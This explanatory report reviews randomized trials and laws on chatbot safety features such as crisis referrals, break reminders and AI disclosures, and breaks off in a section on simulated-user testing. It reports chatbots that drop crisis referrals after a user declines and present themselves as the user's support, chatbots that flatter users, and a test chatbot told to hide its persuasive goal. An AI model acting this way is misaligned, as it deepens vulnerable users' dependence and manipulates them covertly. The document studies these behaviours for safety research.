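# Regulator-Run Randomized Trials of AI Chatbot Safety Features

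## What a regulator-run trial is and which chatbot features it would test

In a regulator-run randomized trial of a chatbot safety feature, a public body with authority over chatbot companies randomly assigns users to different versions of a chatbot and compares what they do. The features are small additions to a conversation: a message with a helpline number, a reminder to take a break, or a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Large chatbot companies began adding safeguards voluntarily in 2024, and since November 2025 a growing number of laws have made some of them compulsory. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers said they use chatbots. Some 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support.

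### A worked example

Suppose a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, has 20,000 users and no break reminder. A regulator wants to know whether a reminder after one hour of continuous chatting would reduce very long sessions. A random-number generator assigns 10,000 users to an arm that gets the reminder and the other 10,000 to a control arm that keeps the existing version. The regulator decides in advance to measure whether each user has at least one session longer than two hours in the following month.

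At the end of the month, 2,000 control users (20%) have had such a session, compared with 1,800 (18%) in the reminder arm. The effect is a fall of 2 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. The relative figure sounds more impressive but is less informative, because a fall from 2% to 1.8% would also be 10%.

Random assignment lets the regulator attribute the difference to the reminder. If users chose whether to turn the reminder on, those who did would probably be people already worried about their habits, who might have cut down anyway. Comparing this month with last month would also capture the effects of school holidays, a new model release and anything else that had changed. Random assignment spreads these influences roughly evenly across the two arms, including traits that nobody thought to measure. With 10,000 users in each arm, chance alone would rarely produce a gap much above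 one percentage point.

Because most chatbot safety features appear only to some users, analysts compare everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they saw the feature. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 people in the reminder arm ever chat for an hour and so see the message, including all 1,800 who continue past two hours. Those 1,800 are 45% of the people who saw the reminder. Comparing that 45% with the control arm's 20% would wrongly suggest that the reminder more than doubled long sessions, because it compares heavy users with all users.

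Comparing whole arms dilutes the measured effect because it includes users whom the reminder could not reach. If 4,000 control users also passed the one-hour mark, the gap of 2 points across whole arms corresponds to a gap of 5 points (45% against 50%) among those who passed it. An analyst may restrict both arms to these users only if the feature cannot change who reaches the trigger. The reminder could change that, since a user who saw it on Monday may well stop at 55 minutes on Tuesday.

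### Who runs trials, and what a regulator would add

Companies run most of the trials that people take part in online. An A/B test can give a million users a new version of a product overnight, and the company already holds the logs of what they did. The company also chooses which outcome to measure, and it has no general duty to publish the results.

Academics publish their findings and can ask questions that a company would rather avoid. But they cannot change the real product without the company's help, so they usually recruit participants and study them on something they control. Staff at a behavioural unit know how to test the wording of a tax letter or the layout of a form, but they also can't run a trial on a company's product unless the company agrees.

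Unlike all of these, a regulator has legal powers over the company. It also earns nothing from time spent chatting, which matters for a feature like the break reminder, because a reminder that works reduces the time users spend chatting, and many companies try to increase that time. A regulator can commit, before anyone knows the result, to publishing it, so that the public learns of a finding of no effect. It can also base a rule on the result, for example by requiring the version that did best.

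A regulator has no chatbot, no users and few engineers, and its power to demand documents or levy fines does not automatically include the power to order an experiment. An agency that has already championed a feature also has an interest in finding that it works. A more basic problem in much of the United States is that it is not obvious which body would run the trial. Most state chatbot laws leave enforcement to the attorney general, and JCOTS describes those offices as often under-resourced and spread thin, with no technical rule-making agency to oversee audits or clarify vague terms.

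### Crisis prompts, friction and disclosures

The features that legislators have chosen fall into three families, and each starts from a different trigger.

A crisis prompt offers a helpline or other urgent help when software classifies a user's message as a sign of suicidal thoughts or acute distress. The immediate aim is for the person to contact someone, and the eventual aim is less self-harm. Either the detector or the message can fail on its own. In one study of responses to adolescent mental-health emergencies that JCOTS summarizes, general-purpose chatbots gave a specific referral 73.3% of the time and companion chatbots 11.1%. These figures measure how often a referral appears. A randomized trial is useful for testing whether a distressed person who sees the referral calls anyone.

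Friction usually begins after a set amount of time. The mild form is a reminder that the user can dismiss, which makes it a nudge; the strong form is a cap that ends the session. The aim is to make continuing a deliberate choice. Legislators have some reason to care about duration, since JCOTS cites research suggesting that longer conversations raise the likelihood of delusional spirals, in which users come to treat a chatbot's fabrications as truth, and can cause a chatbot's built-in safeguards to fail. That research does not establish that reminders shorten conversations.

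Disclosures may stay on the screen permanently, appear at the start of a session or repeat at intervals. Their most basic aim is to correct the false belief that the chatbot is a person. Many supporters also hope the reminders will weaken unhealthy attachments to it. A trial would have to measure these two effects separately, because a user can know that a companion is software and still be attached to it.

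People who have studied the same features disagree about them. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a Washington technology-policy think tank, supports crisis referrals, opposes mandatory time limits in favour of parental controls, and calls warning labels and disclosures "mostly ineffective". JCOTS recommends a permanent disclosure and a break reminder every two hours for users of all ages. Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how far the state should override parents, but whether a disclosure or a reminder changes behaviour is a factual question.

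### What the laws require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve US state laws on companion chatbots. As of September 2026, the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and nine more take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure that the user is talking to an AI system, and a protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harming users and referring them to help.

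New York's law came first. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without "reasonable efforts" to detect such users and refer them to a crisis service, and the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a recurring notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) followed and has been in force since January 2026. It covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for customer service, some video games and voice assistants. That definition depends on what the system can do, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. It probably should if the aim is to reach teenagers, because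 ChatGPT was teenage users' preferred companion in a 2025 British survey that JCOTS cites.

The Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001* (2026) lets operators choose between a permanent disclaimer and an hourly notice that suggests taking a break, so an operator that chooses the disclaimer never has to suggest a break. The Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95* (2026) limits the hourly duty to users the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, are minors.

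California has already rewritten its rules for minors through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported it. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces the three-hour reminder with time caps that only a parent can change.

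| Law | Applies from | Crisis referral | Break | Notice that the chatbot is not human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Sections 1701 and 1702 | 5 November 2025 | Any user who expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | None | Any user, at the start (once a day suffices) and every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Any user who expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Any user whom the chatbot could mislead; known minors always, and again every three hours |
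| Hawaii, SB 3001 | 2026 | Any user whose prompts concern suicidal ideation or self-harm | Hourly reminder for known minors, unless the operator shows a permanent disclaimer | For known minors, a permanent disclaimer or a notice at the start and every hour |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 | Children, with a parent alert or a direct route to a helpline if the threat is imminent | Usage reminders; default caps of one hour a session and two hours a day | Children, with repeats during long conversations |

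California appears to require no break reminders for anyone from 1 January to 1 July 2027. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's provisions for minors when it takes effect on 1 January, but the new duties to remind, cap and notify don't start until 1 July. The crisis protocol for users of all ages remains in force throughout.

Outside the United States, China has the broadest rules in force. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*) and apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Providers must tell users of all ages that they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use (analysis in Just Security). The United Kingdom plans mandatory breaks for under-18s. In the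 United States, the KIDS Act, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2026, would require crisis resources and a three-hour break reminder for minors, but JCOTS found that no federal chatbot law had been enacted by August.

Legislators and their advisers have chosen intervals of one, two and three hours for the same kind of reminder, and the statutes give no reason for the interval. California and Hawaii also combine the break suggestion and the not-human notice in one message, so a two-arm trial of that message could not separate their effects. That would take four arms: neither, the break suggestion alone, the notice alone, and both.

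A newer type of law restricts how chatbots behave instead of requiring added messages. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars operators from giving minors a chatbot that flatters them, claims human emotions or draws on personal matters they mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The state's existing crisis and notice duties remain in place.

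### Whether any law requires evidence that a feature works

None of the three American laws in force at the end of 2026 requires an operator to show that a feature changes what users do. California's SB 243 does require "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and Hawaii's law has a similar clause that adds the risk of self-harm. (Tobey and colleagues credit only Hawaii with such a clause, but California's law has one too.) Both clauses concern only the measurement of risk, so an operator could satisfy them with an excellent detector even if every user ignored the message it triggered.

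SB 243's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, will not fill the gap. An operator must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. The California Legislature specified that the report "shall include only the information listed", which excludes the number of users and the number of people who followed a referral. A rising referral count could therefore mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector. Hawaii also requires annual reports, which go to its health department (Big Island Video News, 2026).

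Some laws taking effect in 2027 go further. Oregon's, which starts on 1 January according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding how a chatbot responds when a user remains suicidal after seeing crisis resources. However, clinical best practices may not be based on any evidence from chatbots.

Adam's Law comes closest to a real requirement. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interface with representative samples of children and parents to make sure that people can find and use the safety features. By January 2029, an independent auditor must describe the operator's mitigations and document the testing "performed to evaluate the efficacy of the mitigations adopted". A randomized trial would fit that wording well, but so would a batch of simulated conversations with no human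 users, because the statute sets no standard for the testing and no threshold for success. The audit provision requires only that whatever testing took place be documented, so much will depend on what auditors come to expect. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report only for cause, while the public sees a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

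### What the Virginia commission found

The JCOTS report, published in August 2026 to advise Virginia's legislators on two chatbot bills, found "little scientific evidence" that design features cause emotional harm across the population. It attributes this to the newness of the technology and the complex social and psychological factors around each user. Much of the research it reviews uses small or unrepresentative samples over short periods. One study examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbot use had seriously harmed them. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of the cases in which these users disclosed suicidal thoughts. That rate is alarming, but a study of 19 people who came forward because of harm cannot show how often harm occurs or which feature caused it.

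This finding is about whether features such as flattery or endless follow-up questions cause harm. The report says less about whether a helpline message or a break reminder prevents harm, though it warns of acting with "untested policy solutions" and notes the lack of independent safety testing. A regulator can test such safety features without first working out how chatbots affect teenagers' mental health in general. That may take many years, and nobody is likely to randomly assign teenagers to grow up with or without chatbots. Comparing two versions of a reminder is a far smaller task. Researchers have already randomized one design feature, flattery, in a representative sample of 3,000 people. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

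JCOTS argues that the extreme cases justify legislating now, even though the evidence is thin. It points to social media, where companies' voluntary commitments did little, the companies guarded their data closely, and legislation lagged while independent science remained unsettled. To improve the evidence, it proposes what it calls legislative learning, in which operators would file risk assessments, incident reports and user complaints, and the commission would review the data after a year. Because those filings would have no control arm, the commission could count incidents but could not separate the law's effect from everything else that changed that year, including the chatbots.

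## What trials of crisis prompts, breaks and disclosures have found

Researchers have tested messages that steer people in distress towards a helpline or other help in at least three randomized trials. These took place on a peer-support app, on a helpline's website and among social-media users, not in AI chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a trial of break reminders or time limits in a chatbot. The best trial of a notice that the chatbot is an AI came out in August 2026, after New York and California had begun to require such notices. It measured political opinions rather than attachment or wellbeing.

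### The Koko trial of a message about barriers

Koko is an online service where people describe stressful situations and other users help them think about them differently. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether Koko users in crisis would be more likely to use a helpline if the app addressed their reasons for not calling.

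Koko's software randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of the app as they opened accounts in August and September 2017. About three-quarters posted something, and classifiers flagged 1,580 users as possibly at risk of serious harm, with human moderators deciding the uncertain cases. The trial compared only these flagged users, 775 in the treatment arm and 805 in the control arm. Excluding everyone else is legitimate because the two versions were identical until the software flagged a post.

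Users in both arms saw a list of crisis resources, such as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. Control users then carried on as usual, while the app first asked treatment users how likely they were to try the resources. The 21.8% who chose "very likely" also carried on as usual. The rest saw a menu of common worries and could tap one to read a few sentences about it. For example, users who feared that a call would bring the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Of these reluctant users, 42.5% chose that fear, but the most common answer was "I just want to chat", at 53.1%.

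Five hours later, Koko asked users in both arms whether they had tried any of the resources. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment arm and 39.8% of the control arm said yes, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. But only 41% of the flagged users answered. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of 4.4 points. At that rate, the app would have to show the message to about 23 people to get one more person to use a crisis service.

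Neither figure is quite right, because the smaller one assumes that none of the users who didn't reply contacted anyone, and the larger one assumes that they did so as often as the users who replied. The response rate was almost the same in both arms, which is reassuring. But the users who didn't reply were slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6% against 45.8%), and high-risk users are the most important people for a crisis prompt to reach.

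The outcome measure is also weak because it relies on users' own reports, which the researchers could not check against helpline records. About half of the flagged users who denied being in crisis said that the software had misclassified them, yet 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up reported using crisis services. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some denials were inaccurate. It could equally mean that some users counted opening a link out of curiosity as "trying" a resource. One of the researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.

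The result is harder to interpret because only the treatment arm answered the question about how likely they were to use the resources, and that question may itself have prompted some people to act. Users who explored more of the worries were no more likely to seek help. That is roughly what one would expect if the question caused much of the effect, but the subgroups were too small to confirm this.

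For a regulator, the main limitation is that both arms saw the helpline list. The trial tested an addition to a crisis prompt, so it can't show whether the prompt itself, which the new laws require, has any effect. A control arm with no helpline information would test that, but withholding the information from people in crisis raises an ethical problem.

The result also depends on detection. Koko's classifiers caught 64% of the posts that trained human coders regarded as signs of a crisis, so roughly a third would have triggered no message. The most common barrier, just wanting to chat, may be larger in a chatbot, because a Koko user had to wait for another person to reply, whereas a chatbot user is already in a conversation that can continue for hours.

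### The Dutch helpline trial

A team in the Netherlands later adapted the idea for 113, the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline. Every month about 3,800 people take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a trial with test-takers aged 16 or over who had severe scores, agreed to take part and did not already say they were very likely to contact the helpline.

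The website randomly assigned 610 people to the new message and 612 to the usual one. Everyone first chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read a general advisory text, while the treatment group read a text written for the reason they had chosen. The treatment text included quotations from a person who had sought help and from two counsellors. Participants could then press a button to exit or one that led to the helpline.

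The trial found no clear difference in its primary outcome, pressing the helpline button. Among participants who finished, 33.1% of the treatment arm pressed it, compared with 35.7% of the control arm. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The trial also found no clear difference among men or middle-aged people, whom the researchers particularly wanted to reach.

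People in the treatment arm said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, averaging 2.78 on a five-point scale against 2.55 in the control arm. They were also slightly more satisfied with the self-test. Because the helpline is anonymous, nobody could check whether they later called. The safer reading is that the message improved stated intentions and satisfaction but had no detectable effect on behavior.

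More than a third of participants (36.8%) dropped out before the end. Dropout was somewhat higher in the treatment arm (241 of 610) than in the control arm (209 of 612). The longer text may have put some people off. When the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, the main result stayed the same.

Several differences between the trials may explain why a similar message seemed to work on Koko but not here. Van der Burgt counted immediate clicks, while Koko asked people what they had done over several hours. Clicks are an imperfect proxy, but the website recorded them directly. The Dutch trial also left out the people most willing to call. The most useful clue is that people in both Dutch arms answered a question about their reluctance, so the arms differed only in the tailored text, whereas on Koko only one arm got a question. Perhaps asking people about their reluctance helps,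 and the text that follows adds little.

More than a third of the Dutch control arm pressed the helpline button, whereas fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers reach the contact page. This comparison also supports the same idea, but only weakly, because the control arm consisted of volunteers. A trial could test the idea properly by adding a third arm in which people see the helpline details and the button but no question.

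### A one-minute exercise against a plain referral

A second Koko trial found by far the largest effect. In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) studied people whom social-media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis and referred to Koko. One arm received the typical response, the number of the American crisis line (988), and the other received a one-minute interactive exercise.

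In the exercise arm, 78.0% of participants reported using the resources they had received, compared with 38.6% in the plain referral arm. Hopelessness also fell further in the exercise arm ten minutes later. The difference, based on about 155 people, was a modest third of a standard deviation or so, with a margin of error from almost nothing to two-thirds.

A gap of 39 points is hard to reconcile with 9 points in the first Koko trial and none in the Dutch one. The outcome is again self-reported, and the two arms may not have been answering about the same thing. A plain referral offers only one option, contacting a crisis line. If the exercise also led to Koko's own online courses, "using the resources" could mean tapping through a short course, which is much easier than calling a stranger. Koko was also involved in both trials that found a benefit, while the helpline's own trial found none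 on its primary outcome. An independent replication that reports helpline contacts separately would be more useful than another trial of the same design.

A study of the courses themselves cannot fill this gap. Dobias (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, examined 6,179 completions of three Koko courses on Tumblr, each lasting five to eight minutes. Hopelessness fell considerably between the start and end of the two courses where it was measured. But the study had no control arm and recorded outcomes only for the 25% to 57% of starters who finished. People who found a course useless or upsetting had probably left before the end. The study is better evidence that many distressed users will complete a short course on a platform they already use.

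### What chatbots do when a user declines help

None of this work involved an AI chatbot of the kind that the new laws cover. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that no research has examined whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. It mentions qualitative research with adults who had used chatbots during crises. None reported using a crisis line, even though the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the referral distressing. Such research cannot show how common these reactions are, but it is a reason not to assume that a crisis prompt is harmless.

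Researchers have studied whether a crisis prompt appears, and by September 2026 it nearly always did. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, each opening with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, and almost all of those recommendations named a specific resource.

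The scripted user then refused help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less.

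The study tested the systems' behaviour, using a fixed script as the "user", so it doesn't show whether a real person would be more likely to call after one recommendation or after ten. Repetition might persuade someone who had refused, or it might make them leave the conversation. How often a model repeats the recommendation is also a poor measure of its attentiveness. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, but after the script changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The researchers also accessed the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

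The audit is still useful to anyone designing a trial. Refusal is a normal response to a crisis prompt, and 78% of the Koko users who were asked did not say they were very likely to use the resources. Most of the new laws require a referral but, unlike Oregon's, don't specify what the chatbot should do next. Nepal and colleagues also found that only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The Koko and Dutch trials tested asking about such barriers. A trial could assign chatbots to mention the helpline once, repeat it, or ask what is stopping the user from seeking help, and every participant would still see the helpline.

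### Break reminders, time limits and other friction

There is much less evidence on friction. Several laws already require break reminders, but no published trial seems to show whether they shorten chatbot sessions or help users.

The closest chatbot experiment had a different purpose. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to do short writing tasks with a conventional chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones. One version rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words and kept its reply to about half the length of the prompt. Another made users draft their own answer before showing the chatbot's. A third showed the reply only while the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid it after 15 seconds. The fifth limited the chatbot to one sentence per turn, and the sixth let it reply only with questions.

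All six versions made the task feel like more work, made it take longer and strengthened people's sense that the text was their own. The effects on what people remembered were less consistent. Because this kind of friction increases the time people spend with the chatbot, a regulator that judged safety features by whether they reduced that time would count it as a failure, even if people were thinking harder.

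Chen and Gero considered making users wait much longer for a reply, but dropped the idea because a long lockout seemed disproportionate in a chat and risked feeling like a punishment. They were not trying to discourage chatbot use, which is more or less the purpose of a break reminder. Their study also tested 24 people doing writing exercises, which is weak evidence of how a teenager would respond three hours into a conversation with a companion chatbot.

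There is more research on social media. Chen and Gero's summary of it found that reminders of a user's goals have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, and delays before an app opens have made people feel more in control. Prompts to think about accuracy have improved the quality of the news people share. Annoyance and frustration recur across these studies.

These findings make it plausible that a break reminder would have some effect in a chatbot, but the two settings differ. Much of the social-media friction interrupts a habit, such as opening an app without thinking. A long conversation with a companion chatbot is less automatic, and the user may already know how long it has lasted. The reminder may also arrive while someone is describing something painful, when a pause could come across as rejection. The chatbot's next message can also invite the user to carry on, which might undo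 the reminder's effect. A trial would therefore have to specify both the reminder's wording and what the chatbot does afterward.

A timer may also not be the right trigger. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. Someone who opens a companion forty times a day for five minutes each time would never see a reminder that requires an hour of continuous use. California's coming daily cap for children would reach a child with this pattern of use, because it adds sessions together. The survey relies on self-reported use and dependence, so it is only a reason to test different triggers.

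A reminder that shortens sessions might not improve wellbeing. In a four-week study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so loneliness may have led people to chat more.

A trial of break reminders could help show whether chatting less affects loneliness. If people in the reminder arm chatted noticeably less, a difference in loneliness between the arms would be evidence of such an effect, unless the reminders themselves changed how people felt. The trial would need to be large, because a small cut in chatting time would probably change loneliness only slightly.

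### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Disclosures have a much better trial behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union's rule on telling people that they are interacting with an AI became applicable. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and the researchers varied only what the page around it disclosed:

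- The control arm (509 people) saw no disclosure.
- The label arm (494 people) saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it.
- The intent arm (497 people) saw the same label, along with the chatbot's actual instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal.

Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Support rose by 12.6 points in the control arm, 13.1 in the label arm and 6.3 in the intent arm. The AI label made no meaningful difference, but disclosing the intent cut the increase roughly in half.

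Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and their data ruled out anything larger. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary null result, which may only mean that a trial was too small. They used the same method to test how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it, and the label had no meaningful effect on either.

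The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every arm, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. People had not missed the label, since 97.8% of the label arm remembered seeing it, though almost 30% of the control arm also remembered a label that had never appeared. The intent disclosure, by contrast, contained something people could not have fully guessed. Participants who saw it argued back more in their own minds and rated the chatbot as colder. They did not end the conversation early, and wrote slightly more messages than the control arm.

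Hardly anyone in this sample had a false belief for a notice to correct. The same should be true of most adults who knowingly open a chatbot app, but it may not be true of young children, or of people who have come to believe during months of conversation that a chatbot is conscious. The notices required of companion chatbots arguably matter most for these groups.

The trial's outcomes are further removed from unhealthy attachment. The closest is warmth towards the chatbot, but participants rated it after a few exchanges about public policy with a system they had no reason to care about. They also saw the label in a single conversation, whereas several laws require repeated notices. Repetition could make a notice more effective, or people could stop noticing it.

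The intent arm suggests a disclosure that nobody seems to have tried, in which a companion chatbot tells users what it has been instructed to do, such as encourage them to come back or express affection, as well as what it is. It is unknown whether this would weaken users' attachment, but the persuasion result is a reason to test it. The disclosure would have to be accurate for each product.

### The case that reminders can harm

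Some researchers think the required notices could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the university, and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University. They start from the observation that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they already know their companions are not human.

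They argue that a reminder might even strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or tell others, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder that the chatbot is not human could therefore encourage more confiding. They also worry about distress, since someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel lonelier when told again that it isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme case a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they point to a young person who died by suicide after expressing a wish to join the chatbot.

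The evidence for these steps is uneven, but the first is well supported. Besides the studies that the two researchers draw on, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found that teenagers could feel guilt, grief or distress even when they knew a companion was artificial. The 98% figure in the persuasion trial is also consistent with the first step, although those participants had no relationship with the chatbot.

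The claim about confiding is less well supported. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language, and disclosed more to the one introduced as human. If that holds more widely, a reminder would reduce confiding, which legislators would presumably want. But the sample was very small, and first conversations may not show how people behave with a companion they have used for many months. The argument about distress and suicidal thoughts rests on a plausible mechanism and a tragic case. No trial has compared the distress of companion users who do and don't see reminders.

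Other researchers favour explicit notices. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, recommends making it clear that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The recommendation is based on a finding that people who disclosed more in companion-like conversations reported lower wellbeing, but this is a correlation, and unhappy people may disclose more. The study did not test whether notices change anything, so it is weaker evidence for notices than for the concern about companions.

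If users already know that they are talking to software, a reminder can only work by bringing that fact to mind at a particular moment, perhaps in the middle of an emotional conversation. Supporters of reminders hope that this will create some healthy distance, and critics fear that it will hurt. Both effects could be real, in different people or at different moments. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back, rather than an end to them, and suggest that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations.

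A trial could test that directly by assigning users of companion chatbots to see a notice at the start of each session, at fixed intervals, or only after an emotional exchange has ended. It would need to run for weeks and measure distress and loneliness as well as beliefs about the chatbot. Existing evidence does not show that "not human" notices are harmful. But it gives little reason to expect much benefit for people who already know they are talking to a chatbot, so even a small risk to isolated users is worth checking.

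### Accuracy warnings

Warnings that a chatbot can be wrong are common, but the evidence about them is weak. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog discusses whether the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to keep users from treating the system as human. It suggests borrowing techniques from work on misinformation, but notes that these may also fail.

Specific warnings may work better than a permanent line of small print. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension in *Safety Nudges* that sends each exchange to a second AI model, usually from a different company, and marks replies that look overconfident, invented, flattering or otherwise risky. Users can click the mark to see which passage caused it and why. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users ran the extension during their ordinary conversations.

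Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the potential harms of AI, and most found the extension useful and unobtrusive. Some described changing their habits. One reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. Across the group, though, greater awareness did not necessarily lead to any discernible change in behaviour. Everyone used the extension, so the study can't separate its effect from that of taking part in research about AI risks. Elangovan and colleagues did not set out to measure whether people caught more of a chatbot's errors, which is what a regulator would most want to know about an accuracy warning.

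### The best trial of each feature

| Feature | Best trial | Outcome measured | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain helpline message | None against no message | None | Whether it leads anyone to seek help |
| Helpline message that addresses barriers | Jaroszewski and colleagues, 1,580 flagged users; Van der Burgt, 1,222 people | Self-reported use of crisis services; clicks to the helpline | Use in an AI chatbot; confirmed contact with a helpline; later self-harm |
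| One-minute exercise | Cohen and colleagues | Hopelessness after ten minutes; self-reported use of resources | Independent replication; helpline contact counted separately |
| Response after a user declines help | None with people; Nepal and colleagues audited 17 chatbots | Number of refusals before the chatbot stopped recommending help | Whether repeating the referral or asking about barriers changes what people do |
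| Break reminder or time cap | None in a chatbot | None | Effects on use and wellbeing; the best interval and trigger |
| Friction on every turn | Chen and Gero, 24 people | Workload, task time, sense of ownership, memory | Everyday and companion use; lasting effects |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 1,500 adults | Political attitudes; warmth towards the chatbot | Attachment and distress in companion users; minors; repeated notices |
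| Disclosure of the chatbot's intent | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, same trial | Political attitudes; perceived manipulation | Any version for companion chatbots |
| Accuracy warning | None randomized; Elangovan and colleagues followed 45 users | Self-reported awareness; changes in chatbot use | Whether people catch more errors |

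## Testing on mock services and with recruited participants

A public body can test a lot without a chatbot company's help. It can have an AI model play the user, build an imitation of the product and recruit people to try it, or give recruited people a real model to talk to. These options are listed roughly from cheapest to most realistic. None of them includes people using their own chatbot for their own reasons, and studying that usually requires a live trial.

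### Simulated users

In a simulated test, one model plays a person described in a written profile, the chatbot replies, and another model grades the transcript against a list of criteria. Because no human takes part, evaluators can simulate a suicidal crisis hundreds of times without putting anyone at risk.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 such conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message, facts the teenager could reveal later and a description of a safe response. A model then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot offered help, refused a request or asked about something new, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting or declining help. The copies were identical up to that point, so a consistent difference in how the chatbot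 behaved afterwards must come from the teenager's reply.

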